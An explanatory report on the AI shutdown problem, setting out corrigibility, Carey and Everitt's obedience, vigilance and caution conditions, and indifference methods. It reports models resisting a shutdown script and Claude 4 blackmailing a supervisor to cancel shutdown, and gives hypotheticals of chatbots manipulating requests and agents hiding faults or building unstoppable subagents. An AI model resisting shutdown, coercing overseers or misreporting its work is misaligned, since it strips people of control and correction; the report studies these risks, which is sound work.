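# Whether Shutdown Instructability Requires More Than a Causally Independent Human Decision

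## The shutdown problem and the conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, the shutdown problem is how to build an agent that does useful work and that people can still switch off when they need to. An agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. For most objectives, an agent achieves more if it keeps running, so one that plans ahead may gain by avoiding shutdown even if nobody gave it self-preservation as a goal.

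An AI system can avoid shutdown by ignoring the command or by preventing it from being given. A chatbot whose user is about to close the window can steer the conversation to something more interesting. An agent that runs a warehouse can leave a problem out of its daily report, so that the manager who reads it sees no reason to shut the agent down. Either system might obey every shutdown command it receives, but its users would still lack control over it, because its behavior can keep them from giving the command when they should.

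Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, already asked for both halves. They called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists correction from outside, and they listed four things that this involves at a minimum:

1. The agent puts up with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
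4. It keeps itself open to correction as it changes, so that any new agents it builds are corrigible as well.

Soares and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. It becomes difficult when an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building other agents without a button.

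In experiments, some language models have resisted a shutdown already under way or put pressure on the person deciding whether to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews the evidence with some scepticism. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In another, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues set thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and told them partway through that calling up the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A plain instruction to comply cut the figure to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad objects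 that the mathematics test covers a single task with no harm at stake, and that a team at Google DeepMind removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining how they were to shut themselves down. Those are fair reasons not to infer a coming catastrophe. But the mathematics test measures what a model does once shutdown is under way, while the email test measures whether it puts pressure on the person who decides, so a model could pass the first every time and still fail the second.

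Writers on the shutdown problem have disagreed about how to state its second half, which limits how the agent may influence whether the button is pressed. Elliott Thornley's 2024 formulation, from which Thorstad starts, forbids the agent to try to prevent or cause a button press. Thorstad drops the ban on causing it, since it may be good for an agent whose actions would lead to disaster to encourage a shutdown request. Even the ban on preventing requests is hard to make precise. Soares and colleagues studied actions that make the agent do worse at its ordinary task and lower the chance that the programmers press the button, but they conceded that some such actions are innocent. For example, an agent may take extra care to ensure that a new subagent obeys shutdown commands, and programmers who notice may then be less likely to press the button.

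The definition in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) requires the agent's behaviour to result in the human requesting shutdown when it is needed, but does not forbid the agent from influencing that request. Indifference methods, by contrast, make the agent plan as if it could not influence the human's decision. An agent with no reason to interfere with the decision may also have no reason to ensure that the human is in a position to make it well.

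### Causal models and interventions

Carey and Everitt state their definitions using causal models. A causal model is a list of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of its direct causes and an element of chance. In his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) explains the idea with a garden sprinkler and a lawn. The sprinkler is on half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler is on and 0.1 when it is off.

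A passer-by who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is on with probability 0.9. If a gardener replaces the lawn with healthy turf, the health of the grass is no longer evidence about the sprinkler, which is on with its prior probability of 0.5. Causal models use the operator do() to distinguish setting a variable from observing it, so P(sprinkler on | grass healthy) is 0.9 but P(sprinkler on | do(grass healthy)) is 0.5. Setting and observing the sprinkler, however, give the same probability of healthy grass, 0.9, because the sprinkler is the cause and the grass the effect.

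*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the general method for computing the effect of do(X = x), which is to replace the rule for X with the constant x and leave all the other rules unchanged. The new value then carries through to everything downstream of X and leaves everything upstream as it was.

A structural causal influence model adds an agent to a causal model by labelling some variables as decisions and others as utilities. A utility variable is a number that measures how well things have gone. A decision variable starts with no rule, only a list of available actions and a list of other variables the agent can observe before it chooses. A policy, written π, supplies the rule by specifying an action for each possible observation. If an agent controls the sprinkler and scores 1 for healthy grass and 0 otherwise, the policy "always on" has an expected utility of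 0.9. Once the policy is set, the model is an ordinary causal model again, so one can compute what would happen with or without interventions.

### From the agent's first action to the human's gain or loss

A shutdown problem, as Carey and Everitt define it, is a model of this kind with one agent, two decisions and a causal path through five variables:

D1 → H → D2 → S → U

The agent acts (D1), and the human then requests shutdown (H = 0) or does not (H = 1). The agent responds (D2), the system shuts down (S = 0) or keeps running, and the human receives some utility U. There may be other variables between these five, and other arrows connecting them. For example, D1 will usually affect U directly, since much of what an agent does helps or harms people whether or not it is later shut down.

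Carey and Everitt separate the agent's decision whether to shut down, D2, from whether shutdown occurs, S, for two reasons. First, an agent may have used its first action to create subagents that do not obey shutdown commands, and these can keep running after the agent chooses to comply at D2. S = 0 therefore means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. Second, some shutdowns bypass the agent's choice, as when someone unplugs a robot. The meaning of S = 0 is obvious for simple machines, but it has to be specified for an agent that runs an electricity network, where an abrupt stop would be dangerous, or for one that has delegated its work to others. Carey and Everitt note that this question has received little attention.

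H follows a rule that may describe a careful supervisor, a distracted one or one who flips a coin. Unlike many economic models, this model does not assume that the human chooses well. U is the human's utility, and the shutdown problem leaves open whether the agent is pursuing a quite different objective. The zero point of U represents a neutral or required level of welfare, and a policy is beneficial if its expected utility for the human is at least zero.

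The shutdown problem has only one request, which is either yes or no. Real supervision goes on over time, but a long interaction can be divided into snapshots. In each snapshot, D2 is the decision due and D1 represents everything the agent has done up to then.

### A chatbot that can reverse its user's request

Carey and Everitt's running example is a highly competent future chatbot, trained to maximise the time that a person spends talking to it. The thesis writes the model out in full. The user's values L are a fair coin: L = 1 if conversation with the chatbot is good for this user by the user's own lights, L = 0 if it is bad. The chatbot first chooses whether to manipulate (M = 1) or not (M = 0). The request then follows the rule

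H = M XOR L,

where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Without manipulation H equals L, so users request shutdown exactly when the conversation is bad for them. Manipulation turns the request round, so that the people who ought to leave ask to stay and the people who ought to stay ask to leave. The chatbot sees the request and chooses O, with O = 0 for stopping and O = 1 for running on (opening a new chat window, say). Nothing intervenes between the choice and the shutdown in this small model, so S = O. The user's utility is

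U = S(2L − 1),

which comes to 0 after shutdown, +1 if the chatbot runs on with a user who benefits, and −1 if it runs on with a user who does not.

Here M corresponds to D1 and O to D2. Carey and Everitt discuss two policies for this example, "respect and obey" and "manipulate and invert". A third, "manipulate and obey", follows from the same formulas and describes an agent that influences the request and then carries it out exactly.

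| Policy | Conversation is bad for the user (L = 0) | Conversation is good for the user (L = 1) | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey (M = 0, O = H) | H = 0, S = 0, U = 0 | H = 1, S = 1, U = +1 | +1/2 |
| Manipulate and obey (M = 1, O = H) | H = 1, S = 1, U = −1 | H = 0, S = 0, U = 0 | −1/2 |
| Manipulate and invert (M = 1, O = 1 − H) | H = 1, S = 0, U = 0 | H = 0, S = 1, U = +1 | +1/2 |

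The first two policies respond to requests identically, so a tester who only sent shutdown commands could not tell the two chatbots apart. Yet one benefits the average user by half a unit and the other harms them by half a unit, entirely because of what happens before the request. The third chatbot manipulates its users and then does the opposite of what they ask. Because the manipulation reversed the request, doing the opposite gives the user what they originally wanted, and the user does as well as with the honest chatbot.

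The model of manipulation is crude. A chatbot trained to prolong conversations would gain from reducing shutdown requests, but manipulation in this model only changes which users make them. Half of all users ask for shutdown whether M is 0 or 1, so an obedient chatbot gains no running time by manipulating them. The example shows how an obedient agent can do harm by influencing shutdown requests, but not why it would do so.

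### Obedience

Obedience is the simplest of the three conditions that Carey and Everitt impose. With all probabilities computed under the agent's policy π, it reads

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Obedience requires that the system would shut down with certainty if the request were set to "shut down". The do() means that the request is imposed rather than observed. Under "respect and obey", a tester who observes H = 0 learns that the conversation is bad for this user, but a tester who imposes H = 0 by typing the command on the user's behalf learns nothing about the user, so the odds that the conversation is bad remain even. The system must stop because of the request, even in circumstances where this user would never have made it. "Respect and obey" and "manipulate and obey" both meet this condition. "Manipulate and invert" fails completely because it keeps running when a shutdown request is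 imposed.

The condition refers to S, so good intentions at D2 are not enough to satisfy it. An agent that has built disobedient subagents, or has let the wiring between the button and the power supply decay, is disobedient in this sense even if it complies willingly. Obedience therefore covers three of the four requirements on Soares and colleagues' list: accepting shutdown, maintaining the shutdown mechanism, and controlling subagents. It does not cover the fourth, which is to avoid manipulation and deception.

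### Vigilance

The second condition concerns the human. Write i for the information that the human has when deciding on the request, which in the model means the values of the variables that directly feed into H. The human is vigilant if

E[U | i] < E[U | i, do(S = 0)] implies H = 0.

Given i, the left-hand side is what the human can expect if events take their course, and the right-hand side is what the human can expect if the system stops. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever the left-hand side is lower. A policy "ensures vigilance" if the human is vigilant with probability 1 when the agent follows that policy.

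Shutdown has a utility of 0 in the chatbot model, so a lapse in vigilance occurs whenever the user can expect a negative utility and has not asked for shutdown. This never happens under "respect and obey", because users for whom the conversation is bad ask for shutdown. Under "manipulate and obey", these users, who make up half of the total, all ask the chatbot to continue and receive −1 instead of the 0 they would have received from shutdown. The policy therefore does not ensure vigilance, although it meets the conditions of obedience and caution.

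Vigilance requires a sensible decision based on the evidence available to the human, so a vigilant human can still be wrong about their own case. Suppose that users cannot tell, at the time of the request, whether the conversation is doing them good. If it is equally likely to help or harm them, continuing has an expected value of 0, the same as shutdown. A user who lets the chatbot continue is then vigilant, although half of such users will be harmed. If the conversation is bad for 60% of users, the expected value falls to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and every vigilant user must request shutdown, including the 40% who would have benefited.

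Carey and Everitt compute both expectations under the policy that the agent actually follows, past and future, regardless of what the human believes about the agent. Under this definition, a person who lets a deceptive agent run because they trust it still commits a lapse if, given the information i, running that agent with its real plans is worse than shutting it down.

Oddly, this makes a user's vigilance depend on how the chatbot will respond. Suppose a conversation is bad for a user, but the chatbot has talked them into asking for more of it. Under "manipulate and obey", that request is a lapse of vigilance. Under "manipulate and invert", the same user, with the same values and the same request, counts as vigilant, because the chatbot will respond by shutting down and the user will lose nothing. By the formula, continuing is never worse than shutdown under this policy, so the user is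 never required to request shutdown. The chatbot therefore ensures vigilance even though it has manipulated every user, and it is disqualified only because it fails the obedience condition.

A human who always requests shutdown is also vigilant. The condition is "if shutdown is needed, then H = 0", so someone for whom H is always 0 cannot violate it, even if they press the button only because the chatbot alarms them. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this, and say that more information about the agent's future policy helps a human to be vigilant with fewer shutdown requests. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a later proposal for agents that accept correction, summarises the condition as keeping a human informed enough to request shutdown when that would be beneficial. The formula itself does not require anyone to be informed, although informing people is the natural way to make them vigilant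 and the only way that leaves much use for the agent.

### Caution

An agent can meet the first two conditions and still be bad for the human if it makes itself indispensable. When switching the agent off would do more damage than leaving it on, a vigilant human has no reason to ask for shutdown, and obedience never comes into play. To close this loophole Carey and Everitt add a third condition, caution:

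E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0.

Shutting the agent down must leave the human, in expectation, no worse off than the neutral level.

All three chatbot policies are cautious, since shutdown under any of them gives the user a utility of exactly 0. The condition would fail if the chatbot instead used the first conversation to take over the user's diary and correspondence, and made a mess that lowered the user's utility by 1 even if the chatbot stayed on to manage it. Shutting it down would leave the user with no one to manage the mess and a total utility of −3. Leaving it running would give 0 to users who like the conversation (+1 − 1) and −2 to those who do not (−1 − 1). Both are better than −3, so no user would have reason to request shutdown and none would, though the chatbot would comply at once if anyone did. The chatbot would therefore be obedient and its users vigilant, but their average utility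 would be −1. Only caution would be violated, because it requires shutdown to give at least 0 and here it gives −3.

Caution depends on an average over everything that might happen under the policy, so shutdown need not be harmless on every occasion. An agent whose early actions do a lot of good can be cautious even if shutting it down later does harm. The condition also doesn't specify when shutdown should occur, so an agent that does no harm and stops immediately fully satisfies it.

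### Shutdown instructability and its weak form

A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that every such policy is beneficial to the human. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) stresses that a beneficial policy need not be shutdown instructable. In the chatbot example, "manipulate and invert" and "respect and obey" are each worth +1/2 to the average user, but of the three policies only "respect and obey" is shutdown instructable.

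Soares and colleagues require that a corrigible agent not *attempt* to manipulate, which depends on what the agent is trying to do, whereas shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. Carey and Everitt count this as an advantage, because one can test for the property without access to the agent's internal workings and without assuming that it maximises anything. But whether an agent has the property also depends on the human. If the chatbot's manipulation has no effect on its users, so that H = L whatever the value of M, then "manipulate and obey" satisfies all three conditions. The same program, with the same intent to manipulate, is therefore shutdown instructable with one population and harmful with another, so certifying an agent by this standard covers only particular people in a particular setting.

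Carey and Everitt also define a weaker property. A policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it ensures vigilance, is cautious, and is obedient "on distribution", which is to say

P(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0.

The weaker form of obedience requires only that the agent never keep running after a shutdown request that the human actually makes. Its formula has no do() operator, so it places no demand on requests that never occur. Full obedience implies the weaker form, because a system that would certainly stop if a request were imposed also stops when one occurs without intervention.

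The reverse fails when nobody requests shutdown. Suppose that the conversation is good for every user (L = 1 always), and that the chatbot does not manipulate but keeps running whatever it is told. Users have no reason to request shutdown and never do, so the chatbot never disobeys a request. Its users are vigilant, shutdown would not harm them, and the policy is weakly shutdown instructable with an expected utility of +1. Yet if a user changed their mind and asked it to stop, the chatbot would ignore them. Nobody could distinguish it from an obedient chatbot using records of past use, because those records would contain no shutdown requests.

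## What it means for the shutdown decision to be independent of the agent

The chatbot that manipulates and then obeys does its harm by changing what people ask for. An obvious remedy is to keep the agent out of the human's decision, so that the request is causally independent of the agent. But "causally independent" can mean at least three things:

- *Factual independence*: nothing the agent does changes the human's request.
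- *Planned independence*: the agent may influence the request, but it chooses its actions as if it could not.
- *No instrumental control incentive*: the agent gains nothing by influencing the request.

Factual independence is about the human's situation, planned independence is about how the agent calculates, and the absence of an incentive is about what would benefit the agent. An argument that establishes one may not establish the others.

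### Whether the agent can change the request

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives a precise way to say that a decision cannot influence a variable. Let H be the human's request, and H_d the request the human would make if the agent took action d. If the causal model has no path from the agent's decision to H, then H_d = H for every d. In the paper's example, a lecturer's decision about whether to put a lecture online affects how many students attend, but not how many are ill.

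The equation has to hold in every case, not just on average. The chatbot's manipulation reverses every request but leaves the overall rate unchanged, so a company that monitored only the rate would find no sign of influence. A company could also make the opposite mistake and take a correlation as proof of influence. If an agent and its manager receive the same warnings of power cuts, the agent may save its work whenever the manager is about to switch it off, even though neither action affects the other.

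Carey and Everitt include a causal path from D1 to H in their definition of a shutdown problem, so factual independence is a limiting case in which the rule for H takes the agent's action as an input but returns the same answer whatever the action is. Real supervisors' requests are rarely independent, because supervisors normally see some of the agent's work, and what they see affects what they ask for. An independent request would have to come from a timer, a coin or a person who ignored the agent.

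### Whether changing the request would pay

In some earlier work on incentives, an agent counted as having an incentive to control a variable if it would benefit from setting that variable to any value it liked. Carey and colleagues object that, by this test, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no means of doing so. Everitt and colleagues' instrumental control incentive counts only influence that the agent actually has and that affects its utility.

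Let R be the agent's own utility, which may be quite different from the human's utility U, and let o be what the agent observes before it acts. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on H if, under every optimal policy, there is some alternative action d for which

E[R_{H_d} | o] ≠ E[R | o].

The right-hand side is the utility the agent can expect from its policy. The left-hand side is the utility it could expect if the human made the request that d would have led to, while everything else still followed from the action the agent actually took. The formula therefore isolates the part of the agent's utility that comes through the request.

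Everitt and colleagues apply the definition to a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by influencing the user's opinions. The system may therefore get more reward by changing those opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The user's opinions may still change, but changing them no longer increases the system's reward.

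They also prove that an incentive on H is possible only if there is a causal path from the agent's decision through H to its utility. A diagram without such a path therefore rules out an incentive, but a path does not prove that there is one. If the obedient chatbot is rewarded for continuing to run, there is a path from manipulation through the shutdown request to the reward, but no incentive, because manipulation does not make shutdown requests any rarer. The chatbot may still manipulate people, since it gets the same reward either way.

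An agent also has nothing to gain by manipulating the person who requests shutdown if it will ignore the request and nobody can enforce it by pulling the plug. This is a worse reason to lack the incentive. The definition covers a single decision, and Carey extends it in his thesis by holding the agent's other decisions fixed. He gives the example of a combination lock that opens at 9-9. An agent that has entered 9 as the first digit gains by controlling the second, but one that has entered 8 gains nothing, because the lock will stay shut. Similarly, in a shutdown problem, the agent's incentive at D1 depends on what it will do at D2.

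Whether an agent has a control incentive can even depend on how one models it. Carey describes a program that uses Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. The program has an instrumental control incentive on the future states that bring reward if one treats all of it as an agent seeking reward, but its effects on those states are side effects if one treats only the part that picks the action as the agent. Any harm the program does is the same under both descriptions. A claim that an agent has no incentive to control the shutdown request is therefore reliable only if the agent has been modelled appropriately.

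### Influence as a side effect

An instrumental control incentive concerns influence that serves the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues explicitly exclude side effects, even those that every optimal policy would have. For example, a recommender might show persuasive videos only because its users already like to click on them. The videos would change the users' minds, but the system would gain nothing from the change.

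Carey covers such cases with a second concept, the impact incentive. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy can move the variable more than some chosen distance from its value under a baseline policy, whether or not doing so benefits the agent. A designer can discourage this by penalising the agent in proportion to the distance. But the penalty gives the agent a new reason to control the variable, which is to keep it near its baseline value.

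Carey recommends penalties of this kind where designers have a clear idea of how the variable should behave, but they are poorly suited to shutdown requests. If the baseline is an agent that says nothing, then an agent that prompts a shutdown by warning its supervisor of a danger is penalized for moving the request away from that baseline. Lack of impact, the planner's version of factual independence, therefore discourages warnings as well as manipulation.

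### Planning as if there were no influence

Planned independence removes the incentive by changing the agent's calculation. Carey and Everitt describe agents that "imagine that D1 does not influence H": when such an agent compares its options, it uses a request that its own actions cannot alter. (The algorithms that do this differ in which request they use.)

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, present a general version of the idea. They choose a variable that the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as a person's political beliefs. When the agent evaluates an action, it assumes that this variable will take the value it would have had under some default action, and it counts only the effects that reach its objective by other routes. The agent has no instrumental control incentive over the variable because the model it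 optimises contains no path from its action to the variable. Its actions can still affect the variable in the real world, and Farquhar and colleagues note that the resulting policy may do so systematically as a side effect.

For example, suppose the warehouse agent keeps its daily reports short and leaves out most problems, because writing a full report takes computing time that it could spend on moving stock. It would do this even if the manager's decision were already fixed, since short reports would still save time. The manager sees few problems in the reports and so never thinks of shutting the agent down. The agent therefore affects the manager's decision every day, even though it plans as if it could not.

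Farquhar and colleagues therefore require more than removing the incentive. The protected variable must also be "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a variable that is stable but open to manipulation to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, but admit that nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable. A manager's opinion of one machine seems less stable than a political outlook, because it may rest on a handful of reports. If the agent leaves a fault out of a report, the manager does not see it, whether the agent left it out to save time or to avoid shutdown.

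### A harmful plan that the human never hears about

Side effects would not matter if the request really were beyond the agent's influence. But factual independence is not enough for safety either, as a very small model shows. (The model and its figures are original here and do not come from Carey and Everitt.)

The agent chooses a harmful plan (D1 = 1) or a safe one (D1 = 0). The human lets it run whatever it does, so H = 1. The system does as the human asks, so S = H, and the human's utility is

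U = S(1 − 3·D1).

The safe plan is worth 1 to the human and the harmful plan is worth 1 − 3 = −2. Shutdown is worth 0 in both cases.

Under the harmful plan, the agent is obedient, because the system would stop if someone imposed H = 0. It is also cautious, because stopping would leave the human at 0. But the human gets −2, because they never learn of the plan and so never ask for shutdown. Vigilance fails because, given the agent's actual policy, continuing is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0, so a vigilant human would have requested shutdown.

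All three kinds of independence hold here. The agent cannot change the request, so it cannot gain anything by changing it, and if it plans as if the request were fixed, that assumption is correct. But this independence does not discourage the agent from choosing the harmful plan if its objective favours that plan.

The fault does lie with the objective, and a well-designed agent would choose the safe plan, but people want a shutdown button largely in case the objective is wrong. The example does not refute Farquhar and colleagues, whose method guards against harm that an agent does by way of the protected variable. Here the harm comes directly from the plan, and the request is stable but wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* makes the more general point that an agent can remain responsive to human intervention without bringing about good outcomes.

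A human who never requests shutdown may be a poor test, so suppose the human requests it at random, with probability q, regardless of the plan. The safe plan is then worth 1 − q on average and the harmful plan −2(1 − q). If the human flips a coin, these values are 1/2 and −1. The harmful plan has an expected loss unless q = 1, but always shutting the agent down also gives up all the value of the safe plan.

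To do better, the human has to find out which plan the agent has chosen. A human who inspected the plan and requested shutdown only if it was harmful would follow the rule H = 1 − D1, and would receive 1 from the safe plan and 0 from the harmful one. But the purpose of inspecting is to make the request depend on the agent's action, so the human's decision would no longer be factually independent of the agent.

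### A warning that changes the request

Sometimes the human cannot inspect the system and has to rely on the agent's report. The hidden-fault example, also original to this report, models this situation. A system has a dangerous fault with probability 0.05, and only the agent can see whether the fault is present. Continuing to run is worth +1 to the human if there is no fault and −10 if there is one, and shutdown is worth 0. The agent's first action, D1, is to report "safe" or "danger". The human requests shutdown exactly when the agent reports danger, and the agent obeys.

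If the agent reports honestly, there are two possible outcomes:

| State of the system | Probability | Report | Request | Human's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.95 | "Safe" | H = 1 | +1 |
| Fault | 0.05 | "Danger" | H = 0 | 0 |

Honest reporting has an expected utility of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The policy is obedient, since the system stops whenever someone requests it, and cautious, since shutdown is worth 0. It also ensures vigilance, since the human requests shutdown after a report of "danger" and has no need to after a report of "safe", when they can expect +1 from letting the system continue. Honest reporting is therefore shutdown instructable, even though the agent's report completely determines whether the human requests shutdown.

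So shutdown instructability does not require factual independence, which in this case would leave the human worse off. A human whose request did not depend on the report could get at most 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, by always letting the system run. The case also supports Thorstad's decision not to forbid agents from causing shutdown requests.

The other two kinds of independence are not necessary either. Suppose the agent reports honestly because it pursues the human's own utility and takes its influence on the request into account. When it sees a fault, it reports danger and the outcome is worth 0. If the human had instead responded as they would have to a report of "safe", the system would have kept running and the outcome would have been worth −10. Because the two values differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the request, by the definition of Everitt and colleagues. This incentive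 to influence whether the human asks for shutdown is what makes the agent useful to the human.

### Informing and misleading

An agent rewarded for continuing to run would also have an instrumental control incentive on the same request, and would gain by reporting that all was well. The incentive is of the same formal kind in both agents, and so is the causal link from report to request, because the human follows the same rule with both and asks for shutdown if the report is "danger". A test that looks only at whether the agent influences the request, or at whether it gains by doing so, will treat the two agents alike, even though their reports depend on the fault in different ways.

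Vigilance can separate them because it takes account of the agent's whole policy, including how its reports relate to the facts. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* restates this condition for a game in which the human's information explicitly includes a message from the agent. In that game, whether the human ought to request shutdown after a given message depends on how strong the message is as evidence, given the agent's policy.

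We can roughly distinguish the two kinds of influence by asking what the human would request if they could see the relevant facts for themselves. In the hidden-fault example, honest reports lead the human to make that request. The chatbot's manipulation steers its users away from it, since they would have made the right request without the manipulation.

This test requires a standard for what counts as the right request, and not every human attitude has one. Farquhar and colleagues want to remove any incentive to shape people's preferences, even toward the "right" ones, partly because perhaps nobody is entitled to decide which preferences are right. That is a good reason to stop a recommender system from influencing its users' politics, but it applies less strongly to a shutdown request, which is right or wrong according to the interests of the person who makes it, even if those interests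 are hard to write down.

An agent can also influence people harmfully without misleading them. When Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair, it may have accurately told the supervisor what would follow a shutdown.

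## Agents that plan as if they could not influence the decision

Indifference methods design an agent's objective so that the agent plans as if it could not influence the human's decision. The two main versions are utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues developed, and causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016. Only causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown, and neither version gives it a dependable reason to keep the human informed.

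### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Carey and Everitt write utility indifference as an algorithm with two inputs. R_task measures how well the agent does its ordinary job, and R_stop measures how well it shuts down. In their analysis, R_stop is 0 if the agent stops and −k if it keeps running, where k is a penalty the designer chooses.

Suppose a designer rewarded the agent with R_task when the human lets it run (H = 1) and with R_stop when the human requests shutdown (H = 0). With a large enough k, the agent would obey at D2. But if at D1 it expected a reward of 10 from working and 0 from stopping, it would gain by making shutdown requests rarer.

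Utility indifference cancels the difference with a compensation payment, f. The algorithm has three steps:

1. For each way of acting at D1, it finds the best behaviour at D2, counting R_task if H = 1 and R_stop if H = 0.
2. It sets f = E[R_task | H = 1] − E[R_stop | H = 0], assuming that behaviour.
3. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, where the reward is R_task if H = 1 and R_stop + f if H = 0.

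(The printed algorithm has R_task + f in the last step. This looks like a misprint, since only R_stop + f gives the result that Carey and Everitt rely on.)

In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10. If the probability of a shutdown request is p, the agent expects 10(1 − p) + (0 + 10)p = 10, which does not depend on p. The same thing happens whatever the numbers: for any way of acting at D1, the agent's expected reward comes to

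E[R_task | H = 1].

At D1, the agent plans as if no shutdown request could come. At D2, the compensation f no longer affects its choice, because f depends only on what the agent did at D1. The agent pursues R_task if the human has let it run and R_stop if the human has requested shutdown. If it cannot see whether the human requested shutdown, it weights R_task and R_stop by how likely it thinks each case is.

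### Why the agent does not prepare for shutdown

An agent that assumes at D1 that it will keep running has no reason to look after anything that matters only if it has to shut down. Carey and Everitt, drawing on Soares and colleagues, say it may neglect a shutdown mechanism that has no other use, the accuracy of the instructions it receives, and the obedience of any subagents it creates.

Suppose the warehouse agent can delegate some of its work to subagents. Its task is worth 10 to it, and fitting the subagents with a stop mechanism reduces that value by 1. The penalty k for running on after a shutdown request is 1,000. If the agent leaves the mechanism out, the subagents will keep working after a request, and the agent will incur the penalty. This doesn't deter the agent, because the compensation f rises to 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which covers the penalty. The agent therefore gains 1 by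 leaving the mechanism out, and it builds subagents that nobody can stop. A larger k would not change this, since f would grow with it.

Causal indifference drops the compensation and scores the agent in two imagined cases:

E[R_task | do(H = 1)] + E[R_stop | do(H = 0)].

The algorithm counts how well the agent does its task when the request is set to "carry on" and how well it stops when the request is set to "shut down". Both cases always count, with weights that the agent cannot alter, so the agent gains nothing by making either request more likely. At D1 it looks for actions that serve it well in both cases, and at D2 it follows the actual request.

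| Subagents | R_task if H = 1 | R_stop if H = 0 | Compensation f | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop mechanism | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Without one | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | −990 |

The causally indifferent agent fits the stop mechanism, because a failure to stop now counts against it however unlikely a real request may be.

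### A request as evidence and a request by fiat

Utility indifference conditions on H = 1, as if the agent had observed the request, while causal indifference sets the request by intervention. The difference matters when the request reflects what the human knows. In the hidden-fault example, suppose the designer has specified the task perfectly, so that R_task is the human's own utility. Suppose also the system runs exactly when the human lets it, so the agent cannot switch itself off.

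Under causal indifference, the agent imagines that the human has let the system run regardless of what the report said. The fault is as likely as before, so the expected value is 0.45 whether the report is honest or false. Shutdown is also worth 0 in both cases. The agent therefore has no reason to report the fault, even though its task is to serve the human.

Under utility indifference, the agent scores higher here by reporting honestly. The human then lets the system run only when there is no fault, so the expected value given H = 1 is 1. If the agent reports "safe" almost regardless of the facts, that value falls to about 0.45. But honesty scores higher only because the agent gets a better score when it runs in good conditions and not in bad ones, and false alarms can also raise that score. Suppose a system without a fault is worth 1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the other half. With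 honest reports, the expected value given H = 1 is 0.75. The agent can raise it to 1 by reporting "danger" on the poorer days as well, but the human's expected utility then drops from about 0.71 to 0.475 because the system stands idle on days when it would have done some good.

This effect depends on the agent choosing its whole reporting policy in advance, with a single compensation for the policy. If it recalculated the compensation after seeing whether there was a fault, it would have no reason to raise false alarms, but also no reason to report real faults.

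### Taylor's two problems

*Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) shows how to build a causally indifferent agent from ordinary probabilities. Someone may press a button at a particular time. The agent should pursue one utility function, U_a, if the button stays up and another, U_b, if it goes down. For example, U_a might reward making paperclips and U_b might reward shutting down.

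The designer adds a hidden mechanism that depends on a three-sided die, X. With a tiny probability ε the die lands on "a", and the mechanism holds the button up however hard anyone pushes. With the same probability it lands on "b", and the mechanism pulls the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility is

U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b,

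where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and q is a weight between 0 and 1. All of the agent's utility comes from the rare cases in which the mechanism controls the button, and in those cases it makes no difference who pushes the button or who guards it. The die therefore does the work of the do() operator. As q approaches 1, the cases in which the button goes down lose nearly all their weight, and the design becomes a variant of utility indifference.

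With q = 1/2, Taylor expects the agent to pursue the average of its two goals until the time when the button may be pressed. It would gather resources and put off important decisions until it could see which goal to pursue. It would have no reason to press the button or to stop anyone from pressing it.

She then describes two problems. One, which she calls "bad bets", is that the agent plans only for cases in which the mechanism controls the button. It therefore acts as if the button's position were unrelated to whether people meant to press it, and accepts bets that make sense only on that assumption. Suppose ε is one in a million, people push the button 10% of the time, and the agent values money equally under both goals. The agent is offered a bet that the button will stay up after a push or go down without one. The real probability of this is one in a million. But in the cases the agent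 plans for, the probability is 10% if the button stays up and 90% if it goes down, which averages to one half. The agent would therefore take the bet at nearly even odds and almost always lose.

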